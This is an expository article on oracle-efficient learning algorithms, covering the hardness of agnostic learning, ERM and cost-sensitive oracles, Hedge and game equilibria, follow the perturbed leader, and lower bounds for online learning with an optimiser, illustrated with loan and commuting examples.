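# Oracle-Efficient Algorithms: Solving Hard Learning Problems by Calling an Optimiser

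## Worst-case hardness and the idea of an oracle

An oracle-efficient algorithm solves a hard learning problem by repeatedly calling an optimiser for a simpler one. Computer scientists call that optimiser an *oracle*. They assume that it solves its own problem correctly on any input, ignore its running time, and then prove that a modest number of calls is enough to solve the harder problem. The approach comes from machine learning theory and responds to a gap between theory and practice. Many basic learning problems are intractable in the worst case, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time unless some widely held conjectures are false. Yet practitioners routinely solve instances of these problems with *heuristics*, practical methods that often work but carry no guarantee. The most familiar is gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps, each in a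 direction that lowers its error. Researchers have built oracle-efficient algorithms for online prediction, decisions with partial feedback, fairness and privacy constraints, and reinforcement learning.

### Few examples, a great deal of computation

Suppose a lender holds records of past loans. Each record has $n$ numbers about the borrower, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and a label that is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The lender wants a linear rule, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and approves the loan if the total reaches a threshold. If each borrower is a point in $n$-dimensional space, the rule approves everyone on one side of a flat boundary, so learning theorists call it a *halfspace*. The set of all halfspaces is the lender's *hypothesis class* $\mathcal H$, the set of predictors the learner chooses from. The obvious way to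 choose is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the hypothesis with the smallest total loss on the data. Here, that means the fewest wrong labels.

Real repayment data will not obey a linear rule exactly. Some careful people lose their jobs, and some reckless ones repay. Data are *realisable* when some hypothesis in the class labels them without error, and *agnostic learning* is the problem without that promise. If borrowers and their outcomes $(x,y)$ come independently from an unknown distribution, an agnostic learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find an $h$ with

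$$\Pr[h(x)\neq y]\;\le\;\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{OPT}=\inf_{h'\in\mathcal H}\Pr[h'(x)\neq y].$$

If the best linear rule is wrong about 8% of borrowers and $\varepsilon$ is 5 percentage points, the lender may be wrong about 13%.

The number of records this takes is small, and the argument is short when the class is finite. Let the $n$ attributes be yes/no questions, and let the lender want a *conjunction*, a rule such as "employed, and no earlier default, and not self-employed". Each attribute can appear as it stands, appear negated or stay out, so there are $3^n$ conjunctions. Take the realisable case first. A conjunction with true error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all of $m$ independent records with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Summing over the class, the chance that any bad conjunction survives is at most $|\mathcal H|e^{-\varepsilon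 m}$, which falls to $\delta$ once

$$m=\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

Servedio (2025) gives this bound as one of the field's starting points in the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. With 100 attributes, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 2,300 records for a class of $5\times10^{47}$ conjunctions. If no rule is perfect, the learner has to estimate the error of every conjunction to within $\varepsilon/2$. A standard concentration inequality then gives a bound of $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$, or about 92,000 records.

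There are infinitely many halfspaces, so we replace $\ln|\mathcal H|$ with the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in the plane it is 3. If three points do not lie on a line, halfspaces can give them all eight labellings, but no set of four points can be labelled in every way. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In $n$ dimensions the VC dimension of halfspaces is $n+1$, and a class of VC dimension $d$ needs on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ records for agnostic learning, whatever the distribution of borrowers. Servedio points out that polynomially many examples are enough even for the class of all polynomial-size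 Boolean circuits, which includes more or less any rule that a computer could evaluate quickly.

So far we have counted only examples. The learner must still find the best hypothesis, and the obvious method is to try them all. At a billion conjunctions per second, trying $5\times10^{47}$ of them would take about $10^{31}$ years. For halfspaces, we need only test boundaries through $n$ of the recorded points, because we can slide and tilt the best boundary until it touches that many. With 10,000 records and two attributes, there are about 50 million lines to test, which a laptop can manage, but with 30 attributes there are more than $10^{87}$ boundaries. There is little hope of a shortcut that removes the dimension from the exponent. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) shows that agnostic learners which output a halfspace in $d$ dimensions need time of about $\varepsilon^{-\lceil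 (d+1)/2\rceil}$, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of *k*-SUM, the problem of finding $k$ numbers in a list that add up to zero.

Realisable data allow shortcuts. Linear programming finds a perfectly fitting halfspace whenever one exists. For conjunctions, the lender can start with all $2n$ conditions and strike out every one that some repaying borrower fails to meet. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits the data. Both methods depend on perfect data. If a clerk records one defaulter as having repaid, the lender will strike out conditions that belong in the rule. Similarly, one mislabelled point can leave the linear program with no solution.

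### The hardness of agnostic learning

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that learning can be hard when the data are imperfect. Take any constant $\varepsilon>0$ and a list of labelled examples with yes/no attributes, such that some conjunction labels a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of them correctly. It is NP-hard to find a halfspace (a linear rule) that labels even a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon$ correctly. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard task, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible. If they are right, then even when some conjunction fits 99% of the lender's records, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear rule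 that fits 51%. The result could not be extended to a threshold below one half, because either "approve everyone" or "refuse everyone" always fits at least half the records.

Since every conjunction is also a halfspace, the theorem covers agnostic learning of halfspaces by halfspaces and of conjunctions by conjunctions. It followed a long series of weaker results. Feldman and colleagues recount that earlier proofs for halfspaces ruled out only approximations within a factor of 261/262 of the best possible agreement, then 415/418, then 84/85. In 2006 Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman with other colleagues, lowered this factor to $1/2+\varepsilon$ for data that some halfspace nearly fits.

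The proof starts from Label Cover, a puzzle that involves assigning each vertex of a network one of $R$ labels to satisfy constraints on the edges. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles that have a nearly perfect labelling from puzzles in which every labelling violates almost all the constraints. Feldman and colleagues turn each puzzle into a data set with a block of $R$ yes/no attributes for every vertex, so that a labelling corresponds to a rule that checks one attribute per block. If a good labelling exists, its rule fits nearly all the examples. However, the positive and negative examples agree in their first four moments (averages, correlations and the like). A halfspace that spreads its weight thinly over many attributes therefore produces almost the same distribution of totals on both, and classifies only about half the examples correctly. A halfspace that does better must put heavy weight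 on a few attributes, and those attributes yield a labelling that satisfies a non-negligible share of the constraints. An efficient learner could therefore be used to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

The theorem applies only to learners that must output a halfspace, and a lender might not care whether the final rule is one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, proved the same kind of hardness for learners that may also output thresholds of polynomials of any constant degree. For learners with no restriction on their output, the evidence rests on stronger assumptions. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, showed that agnostic learning of halfspaces is still hard if finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard. Cryptographers rely on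 assumptions of this sort, but nobody has derived them from P ≠ NP.

Even on realisable data, computation can be the bottleneck when examples are few. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* with a class of VC dimension 1. Each function in the class corresponds to a logical formula and a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true and false values that makes the formula true. The assignment is written in an error-correcting code. On inputs that begin with a copy of the formula, the function outputs one bit of the encoded assignment, and on all other inputs it outputs 0. One informative example reveals the formula. A learner with unlimited time can then search for the assignment and recover the entire function, so a constant number of examples is enough. A learner with on the order of $n$ examples does not need to search,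 because the examples already contain most of the encoded bits.

Between those two amounts of data, learning is computationally hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm learns the class from $O(\log n)$ examples. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, there is a constant $\delta$ such that learning from $\delta n$ examples takes time exponential in $n$, while a constant factor more data allows learning in linear time. These bounds hold even if the learner can output a hypothesis outside the class. Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if fast randomised algorithms existed for all of NP, then ERM would be fast for almost every class in common use, and learners could reach the VC sample size in polynomial time. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse, so ERM is the hard step, and learners can reach that sample size efficiently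 across all these classes only if NP has fast randomised algorithms.

### What hardness leaves open about a given data set

None of these theorems predicts how an algorithm will perform on the lender's own records. NP-hardness concerns the worst input. Feldman and colleagues' hard data sets encode puzzles, with moments deliberately matched, and there is no reason to expect any population of borrowers to look like that. An algorithm could fail on all of these data sets and still succeed on every table a bank has ever kept. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, urges similar caution about computational lower bounds because they traditionally describe the worst case, and recommends studying how algorithms perform on average.

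Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change which problems are efficiently solvable. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability below one half, polynomial-time algorithms can learn both conjunctions and halfspaces, as Servedio explains. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2005), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, allowed arbitrary labels but assumed uniformly distributed inputs. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace in time polynomial in $n$ for any constant $\varepsilon$. Even for Gaussian inputs, though, which are about as well behaved as data get, Tiegel proved a lower bound on the running time whose exponent grows almost as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Constants aside, an excess error of 10% could then mean a running time around the hundredth power of the dimension.

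More data can also help, as it does in Blanc and colleagues' class. Soltanalian (2026), in *From NP-Hardness to Exact Tractability Through Sample Abundance*, studied the problem of choosing $\pm1$ signs whose products match as many noisy observations as possible, which is NP-hard in the worst case. When each product involves a random triple of signs and the errors are independent, on the order of $n/\log n$ additional noisy readings let an algorithm compute the exact optimum in nearly linear time with high probability. The original data already determined that optimum, and the extra readings only helped the algorithm find it.

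None of these theorems covers a lender who runs a standard heuristic on ordinary, messy records. The inputs are not Gaussian, the errors are not coin flips, and there is no proof that the heuristic works, though it may well do so.

### Oracles

The oracle model turns this situation into an explicit assumption. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, give a general form. The oracle takes examples $(x_i,z_i)$ with weights $w_i$ and loss functions $\ell_i$. Write $W(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(f(x_i),z_i)$ for the total weighted loss of a function $f$ on these examples. The oracle returns a function $\hat f$ from a class $\mathcal F$ whose total is within $\alpha$ of the lowest in the class:

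$$W(\hat f)\;\le\;\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}W(f)+\alpha .$$

An exact oracle has $\alpha=0$. The *ERM oracle* for classification is the special case in which the loss counts mistakes:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Deng and colleagues give the usual defence of the assumption, which is that methods such as stochastic gradient descent appear to solve such problems routinely, regardless of their worst-case hardness.

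An algorithm is *oracle-efficient* if it runs in polynomial time and makes polynomially many oracle calls, when each call is assumed to be fast. The algorithm must still write down every data set it passes to the oracle, so those data sets must be of polynomial size. The hypothesis class can be exponentially large or infinite, because the algorithm accesses it only through the oracle. This gives a conditional guarantee that anyone who can do ERM on these data sets can also solve the harder problem, but it does not make ERM itself easier. An oracle also does not overcome every obstacle. No efficient algorithm can use one to predict well against a fully worst-case adversary in online learning, and even checking a classifier for unfairness across very many groups is a hard problem.

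Mistakes often differ in price. A *cost-sensitive classification* (CSC) oracle handles examples that each carry their own cost for each possible prediction. If $C_i^k$ is the cost of predicting $k$ on example $i$, the oracle returns

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^m C_i^{h(x_i)}.$$

With two possible predictions this is weighted ERM in disguise. Let $y_i$ be the cheaper prediction on example $i$. Whatever $h$ predicts, it pays at least the smaller cost, and it pays the difference on top if it picks the dearer option:

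$$C_i^{h(x_i)}=\min(C_i^0,C_i^1)+|C_i^0-C_i^1|\,\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

The first term does not depend on $h$, so minimising total cost is the same as minimising weighted mistakes, with weight $|C_i^0-C_i^1|$ and label $y_i$. If refusing a loan costs nothing, a default costs £1,000 and a repaid loan earns £150, then every past defaulter becomes an example with label 0 and weight 1,000, and every borrower who repaid becomes one with label 1 and weight 150. An additive error $\alpha$ in the weighted problem carries over unchanged, but a multiplicative guarantee, such as coming within 10% of the optimum, does not, because the constant term changes the ratio.

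Conversions like this one are studied in a research programme called *learning reductions*, which Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny helped to start in the 2000s. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) summarises a decade of this work. A learning reduction transforms complicated examples into simpler ones, runs an ordinary learning algorithm on those, and translates the predictions back. For instance, one can sort items into $k$ classes by training a yes/no classifier for each class. If these classifiers have an average error rate of $\epsilon$, the combined classifier has an error rate of at most $(k-1)\epsilon$. This bound is uninformative when the yes/no problems are noisy, so later work on reductions measures excess loss over the best possible predictor. Oracle-efficient algorithms are a further type of reduction. They compare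 the learner with the best member of a class of limited capacity and call an optimiser over that class.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worry that any reduction may turn easy problems into hard ones. For example, if there are three classes and a single feature equals 1, 2 or 3 according to the class, a threshold on the feature can easily separate any two classes, but no threshold separates class 2 from the other two, because they lie on either side of it. The case for treating a heuristic as an oracle is based on its record with natural data. An oracle-efficient algorithm calls the heuristic on data with invented weights, costs or labels, and its record is weaker evidence that it will work there.

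### Regret and multiplicative weights

Many oracle-efficient algorithms borrow a tool from online learning, where decisions come one after another and nothing need be random. In each round $t$ the learner spreads its choice over $N$ options by picking a probability distribution $p_t$. It then sees a loss $\ell_t(i)\in[0,1]$ for every option $i$ and suffers the average $p_t\cdot\ell_t$. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best fixed option in hindsight,

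$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\cdot\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(i),$$

and a *no-regret algorithm* is one whose regret per round tends to zero, even if an adversary picks the losses.

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) gave the standard example, Hedge. It keeps one weight for each of $N$ options, initially $1/N$. In each round $t$ it plays the options in proportion to their weights, then multiplies the weight of option $i$ by $\beta^{\ell_t(i)}$, where $\ell_t(i)$ is the option's loss in that round and $\beta<1$ is fixed, so options lose weight as they incur losses. Arora, Hazan and Kale show that the same multiplicative update appears in algorithms from many fields.

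The analysis follows the total weight. Because $\beta^r\le1-(1-\beta)r$ for $r$ between 0 and 1, round $t$ multiplies the total by at most $1-(1-\beta)\,p_t\cdot\ell_t$, which is at most $e^{-(1-\beta)p_t\cdot\ell_t}$. If $L$ is Hedge's total loss, the final total is therefore at most $e^{-(1-\beta)L}$. It is also at least the weight of the best option alone, $\beta^{L^*}/N$, where $L^*$ is that option's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

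$$L\le\frac{L^*\ln(1/\beta)+\ln N}{1-\beta},$$

and with $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln N/T})$ the regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln N}+\ln N$, or $O(\sqrt{T\log N})$. Freund and Schapire note that no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor.

If the options are the $3^{100}$ conjunctions on 100 attributes, then after 100,000 loans Hedge's average loss is within 0.05 of the best conjunction's, with no assumption about where the borrowers come from. Much as with exhaustive ERM, the regret depends on $\log N$ but the running time is linear in $N$, because Hedge updates every weight in every round. Here that means $5\times10^{47}$ multiplications per loan, so Hedge can be run directly only when there are few enough options to list.

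### From no regret to equilibrium

A player in a two-player game may need only a short list of options. Let $M(i,j)\in[0,1]$ be the row player's loss when the row player picks $i$ and the column player picks $j$. The column player wants to maximise this loss, so the game is zero-sum. Write $M(p,q)$ for the expected loss when the players draw $i$ from $p$ and $j$ from $q$ independently. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, the game has a value $v$ such that the row player can guarantee an expected loss of at most $v$ and the column player can guarantee that it is at least $v$.

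Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed how to find near-optimal strategies for both players by letting them play repeatedly. In round $t$ the row player chooses $p_t$ by Hedge. The column player replies with $j_t$, the best single column against $p_t$; a subroutine that finds it is a *best-response oracle*. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_t$ and $\bar q$ the distribution that picks one of $j_1,\dots,j_T$ uniformly at random. Then

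$$\max_q M(\bar p,q)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\max_q M(p_t,q)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_t M(p_t,j_t)\;\le\;\min_p M(p,\bar q)+\Delta_T,$$

where $\Delta_T=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}+\ln N/T$. The first inequality holds because a single reply to the average does no better than a separate best reply in each round. The equality is the definition of $j_t$, and the last step is Hedge's regret bound divided by $T$. Since $v$ lies between $\min_p M(p,\bar q)$ and $\max_q M(\bar p,q)$, both $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ guarantee the value of the game to within $\Delta_T$. Neither player can gain more than $\Delta_T$ by switching strategy, which makes the pair an approximate equilibrium.

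The bound does not depend on the number of columns. Suppose the lender wants a linear rule that does well in each of ten regions. The row player spreads weight over the regions, with one minus the error rate as its loss, and the column player chooses a halfspace. The column player's best response to given weights is the halfspace with the smallest weighted error, and finding it takes one call to an ERM oracle. With $N=10$ and $T=2{,}000$, $\Delta_T$ is about 0.049. After 2,000 calls the lender has 2,000 halfspaces and can draw one of them at random for each applicant. This gives a *randomised classifier* whose error in the worst region, measured on the records, is within 0.049 of the smallest that any mixture of halfspaces could achieve.

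If the heuristic behind the oracle misses the best reply by $\alpha_t$ in round $t$, the same inequalities hold with the average of the $\alpha_t$ added to $\Delta_T$, so a few bad calls out of 2,000 do little harm. But the lender usually cannot tell how large the $\alpha_t$ are, because measuring them would require the true optimum of the weighted problem.

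## Follow the perturbed leader: online decisions from an offline optimiser

Even when there are too many options for Hedge, a fast optimiser can often find the one that did best on past data. *Follow the perturbed leader* (FTPL) turns such an optimiser into a no-regret algorithm. In each round it adds random noise to the past losses, calls the optimiser once and plays the option it returns.

The statistician James Hannan published the idea in 1957, for repeated games. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, report that few people besides his students knew the details until the 1990s, perhaps because his notation was cryptic. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, extended the method to a large family of structured problems and gave a much simpler proof.

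### The daily route

A commuter drives every morning from the south-west corner of a town to the north-east corner. The town measures 20 by 20 blocks, and all its streets run one way, north or east. Each street segment adds a delay of 0 to 1 minute, and these delays can change in any way from day to day. After each trip, the commuter learns the delay on every segment from a traffic website.

Every route has 20 segments going north and 20 going east, in some order, so there are about $1.4\times10^{11}$ routes, but they share only 840 segments. Over the whole period, the commuter wants to spend little more time in traffic than the best single route would have taken. (Competing with the best route for each separate day is impossible in general.) Hedge could do this by treating each route as an option, but it would need about 140 billion multiplications every morning. The offline problem, finding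 the quickest route when the delay on each segment is known, is much easier. A shortest-path solver does this almost instantly, and it will be the oracle.

### Why following the leader fails

The obvious way to use the solver is to give it the total delay on each segment so far and drive the route it returns. This is called *following the leader*. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the rule is optimal if each round's losses are independent draws from the same distribution. Against arbitrary losses it can fail badly, as a small example from Kalai and Vempala shows. Suppose there are only two routes, a bridge and a tunnel, with these delays in hours:

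| Day | Bridge total so far | Tunnel total so far | Choice | Bridge today | Tunnel today | Commuter's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | bridge (tie) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | tunnel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the pattern continues, the commuter switches every day and always meets the jam. After 100 days the commuter has lost 99 hours, but would have lost 49.5 by driving through the tunnel every day.

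A cleverer deterministic rule would not help, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict the commuter's route each day and delay only that route by an hour. After 100 days the commuter has lost 100 hours. The delays on the two routes total 100 hours, so the commuter would have lost at most 50 by always taking the less delayed one. Any rule with low regret against every sequence must therefore randomise.

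### The algorithm and its guarantee

Kalai and Vempala describe each decision by a vector $d$ from a set $\mathcal D\subset\mathbb R^n$. Each round has a loss vector $s_t$, and decision $d$ costs $d\cdot s_t$. For the commuter, $n=840$, $d$ has a 1 for every segment on the route and a 0 elsewhere, and $s_t$ lists the day's delays. The oracle solves

$$M(s)\in\arg\min_{d\in\mathcal D} d\cdot s .$$

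In round $t$, FTPL does the following:

1. Add up the past loss vectors, $S_{t-1}=s_1+\dots+s_{t-1}$.
2. Draw a noise vector $p_t$ with $n$ independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and $1/\varepsilon$.
3. Call the oracle once to get $d_t=M(S_{t-1}+p_t)$.
4. Play $d_t$, then observe $s_t$.

The guarantee depends on three quantities. $D$ is the largest distance between two decisions, measured by adding up the absolute differences of their coordinates. $R$ is the most that any decision can cost in one round, and $A$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values in a loss vector. The expected total loss is at most

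$$\min_{d\in\mathcal D} d\cdot S_T+\varepsilon RAT+\frac D\varepsilon ,$$

and with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{D/(RAT)}$ the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{DRAT}$. Regret therefore grows as the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for Hedge. The number of decisions does not appear at all. On a network with $m$ edges and $n$ nodes, $D$ and $R$ are of order $n$ and $A$ is at most $m$, so the regret is $O(n\sqrt{mT})$.

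For the bridge and the tunnel, $D=2$ and $R=A=1$. Over 100 days the formula gives noise of up to 7.07 hours on each route and a regret of at most 28.3 hours. The route that is about to jam leads by only half an hour, and with this much noise FTPL picks it with probability 0.57. FTPL's expected total is 56.5 hours, 7 more than the tunnel's, so its expected regret is well below the bound.

For the whole town, $D=80$, $R=40$ and $A=840$, so the bound is about $3{,}300\sqrt T$ minutes. The average falls to about a minute a day only after ten million days, which is too long to help a commuter. But the same problem arises in network routing, where a router that chooses routes for 1,000 packets a second completes ten million rounds in under three hours. The bound for Hedge would be about $290\sqrt T$, less than a tenth as large. It is not clear how much of this difference reflects a difference in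 actual regret. Cohen and Hazan (2015), in *Following the Perturbed Leader for Online Structured Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds on FTPL's regret in structured problems like this one, but a gap remains between them.

### Why noise works

The proof starts with an imaginary player who knows the losses of round $t$ in advance and plays $M(S_t)$ in that round. Let $B_t=\min_d d\cdot S_t$ be the lowest total loss of any fixed decision over the first $t$ rounds. The decision $M(S_t)$ has a total loss of exactly $B_t$ over those rounds. Its loss over the first $t-1$ rounds is at least the minimum, $B_{t-1}$, so its loss in round $t$ is at most $B_t-B_{t-1}$. Summing over all rounds shows that the imaginary player's total loss is at most $B_T$, so the player has no regret.

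Now add noise. If the losses do not depend on the learner's choices, drawing fresh noise every round gives the same expected loss as drawing one vector $p$ at the start and keeping it. We can then treat $p$ as the loss vector of an extra round 0. Write $d^*$ for the best decision on the real losses. Applying the argument above to all the rounds, including round 0, gives

$$M(p)\cdot p+\sum_{t=1}^T M(S_t+p)\cdot s_t\;\le\; d^*\cdot(S_T+p)=B_T+d^*\cdot p .$$

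Moving $M(p)\cdot p$ to the right-hand side leaves $B_T+(d^*-M(p))\cdot p$. The coordinates of $d^*$ and $M(p)$ differ by at most $D$ in total, and no coordinate of the noise exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, so the noise adds at most $D/\varepsilon$ to the bound on the imaginary player's total.

Today's losses are not available when FTPL chooses, so it plays $M(S_{t-1}+p)$ instead of $M(S_t+p)$. The point $S_{t-1}+p$ is uniformly distributed over a cube with sides of length $1/\varepsilon$, and $S_t+p$ over the same cube shifted by $s_t$. When the noise is large compared with one day's losses, the two cubes overlap almost completely. A shift of $a$ along one axis moves a fraction $\varepsilon a$ of the cube out of the overlap, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon A$ lies outside it. On the overlap, the oracle receives the same inputs and returns the same decisions. Elsewhere, FTPL loses at most $R$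 more than the imaginary player. This adds at most $\varepsilon RA$ per day, or $\varepsilon RAT$ in total, which completes the proof.

The argument requires an exact or nearly exact oracle, because a multiplicative error in the first step can compound over the rounds. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (Hazan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses different algorithms for less accurate optimisers.

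### How much noise to add

More noise makes FTPL harder to exploit but slower to learn. We can see both effects by computing the expected regret over 100 days for the bridge and the tunnel, first with the alternating delays and then with a bridge that always jams for an hour and a tunnel that is always clear:

| Noise on each route (hours) | Regret, alternating delays | Regret, tunnel always clear |
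|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 37.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 7.07 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.7 | 16.9 |

A commuter who adds little noise is nearly as predictable as one who follows the leader, while one who adds 100 hours of noise is still trying the bridge after weeks of jams.

The best $\varepsilon$ depends on $T$, which the learner may not know, so Hannan let the noise grow over time. If its range in round $t$ is $\sqrt t/\varepsilon$, the bound is $2\varepsilon RA\sqrt T+D\sqrt T/\varepsilon$ for every $T$, and the best $\varepsilon$ no longer depends on $T$. With that $\varepsilon$, the bound is only $\sqrt2$ times as large as when $T$ is known. Kalai and Vempala also analyse noise with an exponential distribution, for which the expected loss is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the best total, plus a term of order $(AD\log n)/\varepsilon$. This guarantee is better when the best decision loses very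 little.

Drawing fresh noise each round protects against an adversary who reacts to the learner's choices. If the commuter kept the same noise vector, such an adversary could work it out from those choices and place the jams accordingly. When the losses do not react to the learner, Kalai and Vempala avoid most oracle calls by correlating the noise across rounds. Their lazy version draws a random grid with spacing $1/\varepsilon$ at the start. Exactly one grid point lies in the cube above $S_{t-1}$, and the algorithm passes that point to the oracle. Each point has the distribution that FTPL requires, but a new oracle call is needed only when the point changes, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon A$ per round. Our router would need about 130,000 shortest-path computations for its ten million packets.

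Kalai and Vempala apply the lazy version to binary search trees, where frequently requested items should sit near the top. Finding the best tree for $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, which is too slow to repeat before every lookup. The lazy version rebuilds the tree only about $\sqrt{nT}$ times in expectation over $T$ lookups.

### Time per round

Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for shortest paths, takes on the order of $m+n\log n$ steps. For the town's $n=441$ junctions and $m=840$ segments, that is about 5,000 steps, ignoring constants, compared with $1.4\times10^{11}$ weight updates for Hedge. A faster solver speeds up FTPL without a new proof. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm to beat Dijkstra's running time on sparse directed networks, and *A Faster Directed Single-Source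 Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improves on that result.

Multiplicative weights don't have to be run route by route, so the comparison is a little unfair. A route's total delay is a sum over its segments, so its weight $\beta^{d\cdot S}$ is a product with one factor per segment. *Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2003) uses this to update the weights of all routes implicitly, storing numbers only for the segments. *Online Dynamic Programming* (2017) extends the idea to other problems that dynamic programming can solve. But each problem needs a suitable decomposition, whereas FTPL works with any optimiser for the linear problem. FTPL can also replace Hedge in a two-player game when a player has too many options to list, as in an algorithm for fairness across very many subgroups.

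A commuter without a traffic website knows only how long the trip took, and must estimate the delays on individual segments from total trip times. For general decision sets, the best known regret bound for FTPL with this feedback remained at order $T^{2/3}$ for two decades. Wei (2026), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, improved it to order $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the dimension. Wei showed that noise from one fixed distribution cannot satisfy the stability condition behind other methods' $\sqrt T$ bounds, and so used Gaussian noise with more variance in directions where past estimates have been large. The AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed this choice of noise. The algorithm still uses only a linear optimiser, but it needs on the order of $\sqrt T$ calls per round to form its estimates.

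### Linear losses in few dimensions

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) points out that FTPL requires decisions that fit into a low-dimensional space and losses that are linear in that space. This is why FTPL can take so little computation for the commuter. The history reduces to 840 totals, the noise is 840 random numbers, and the noisy problem is another shortest-path problem for the same solver.

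Suppose instead that the commuter cares only about arriving by nine, and loses 1 on each late day and 0 otherwise. This loss is not a sum over segments, so the 840 totals no longer determine which route would have been late least often, and a shortest-path solver cannot find it. We could make the losses linear again by giving each route its own coordinate, but then FTPL would have to draw 140 billion random numbers every morning. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) applies FTPL to non-linear losses directly, but its oracle must minimise the sum of all the past loss functions plus a random linear term, which is usually a much harder problem.

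The lender from the previous section has the same difficulty. A rule's mistake count is linear only if every possible borrower has a coordinate, and with 100 yes/no attributes there are $2^{100}$ possible borrowers. Two rules can disagree on all of them, so $D$ can be $2^{100}$, and the regret bound is worse than the trivial bound of $T$ until the lender has seen about $5\times10^{30}$ loans. Later versions of FTPL, such as the one in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026), instead put noise on the borrowers seen so far, but they require restrictions on how the adversary picks borrowers.

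## When an optimiser does not help: lower bounds for online learning

Follow the perturbed leader needs losses that are linear in a small number of coordinates. For losses without this structure, Hazan and Koren proved that an optimiser can reduce the computation in online learning from about $N$ steps to about $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of options. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, so the number of steps is still exponentially large when $N$ is.

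### Optimisable experts

In their model the learner chooses among $N$ options, called experts. An adversary fixes a sequence of actions $y_1,y_2,\dots$, and expert $x$ suffers the loss $\ell(x,y_t)\in[0,1]$ in round $t$. The learner does not know the function $\ell$ at the start and can access it only through two oracles. The *value oracle* returns $\ell(x,y)$ for one expert and one action. The *optimisation oracle* takes a list of actions with weights $q(y)$ and returns the best expert against it:

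$$\mathrm{Opt}(q)\in\arg\min_x\sum_y q(y)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Each call to the optimiser counts as one step, but the learner also has to write down the list, so a query that lists a million new actions takes a million steps. An algorithm's running time is the total number of steps it takes to bring its average regret below $\varepsilon$.

Hazan and Koren give an algorithm with running time $\tilde O(\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee an average regret below $1/2$ in fewer than about $\sqrt N$ steps.

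If $N=10^{12}$ and the data were independent draws from a distribution, the sample size would depend on $\log_2N$, about 40. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the agnostic bound from the first section gives about 26,000 records and a single ERM call. Online, the learner needs on the order of $\sqrt N$ steps, or a million, just to get average regret below $1/2$. The exponential gap between $\log N$ and $\sqrt N$ was a surprise because many earlier results had suggested that any problem with an efficient offline solution could also be solved efficiently online.

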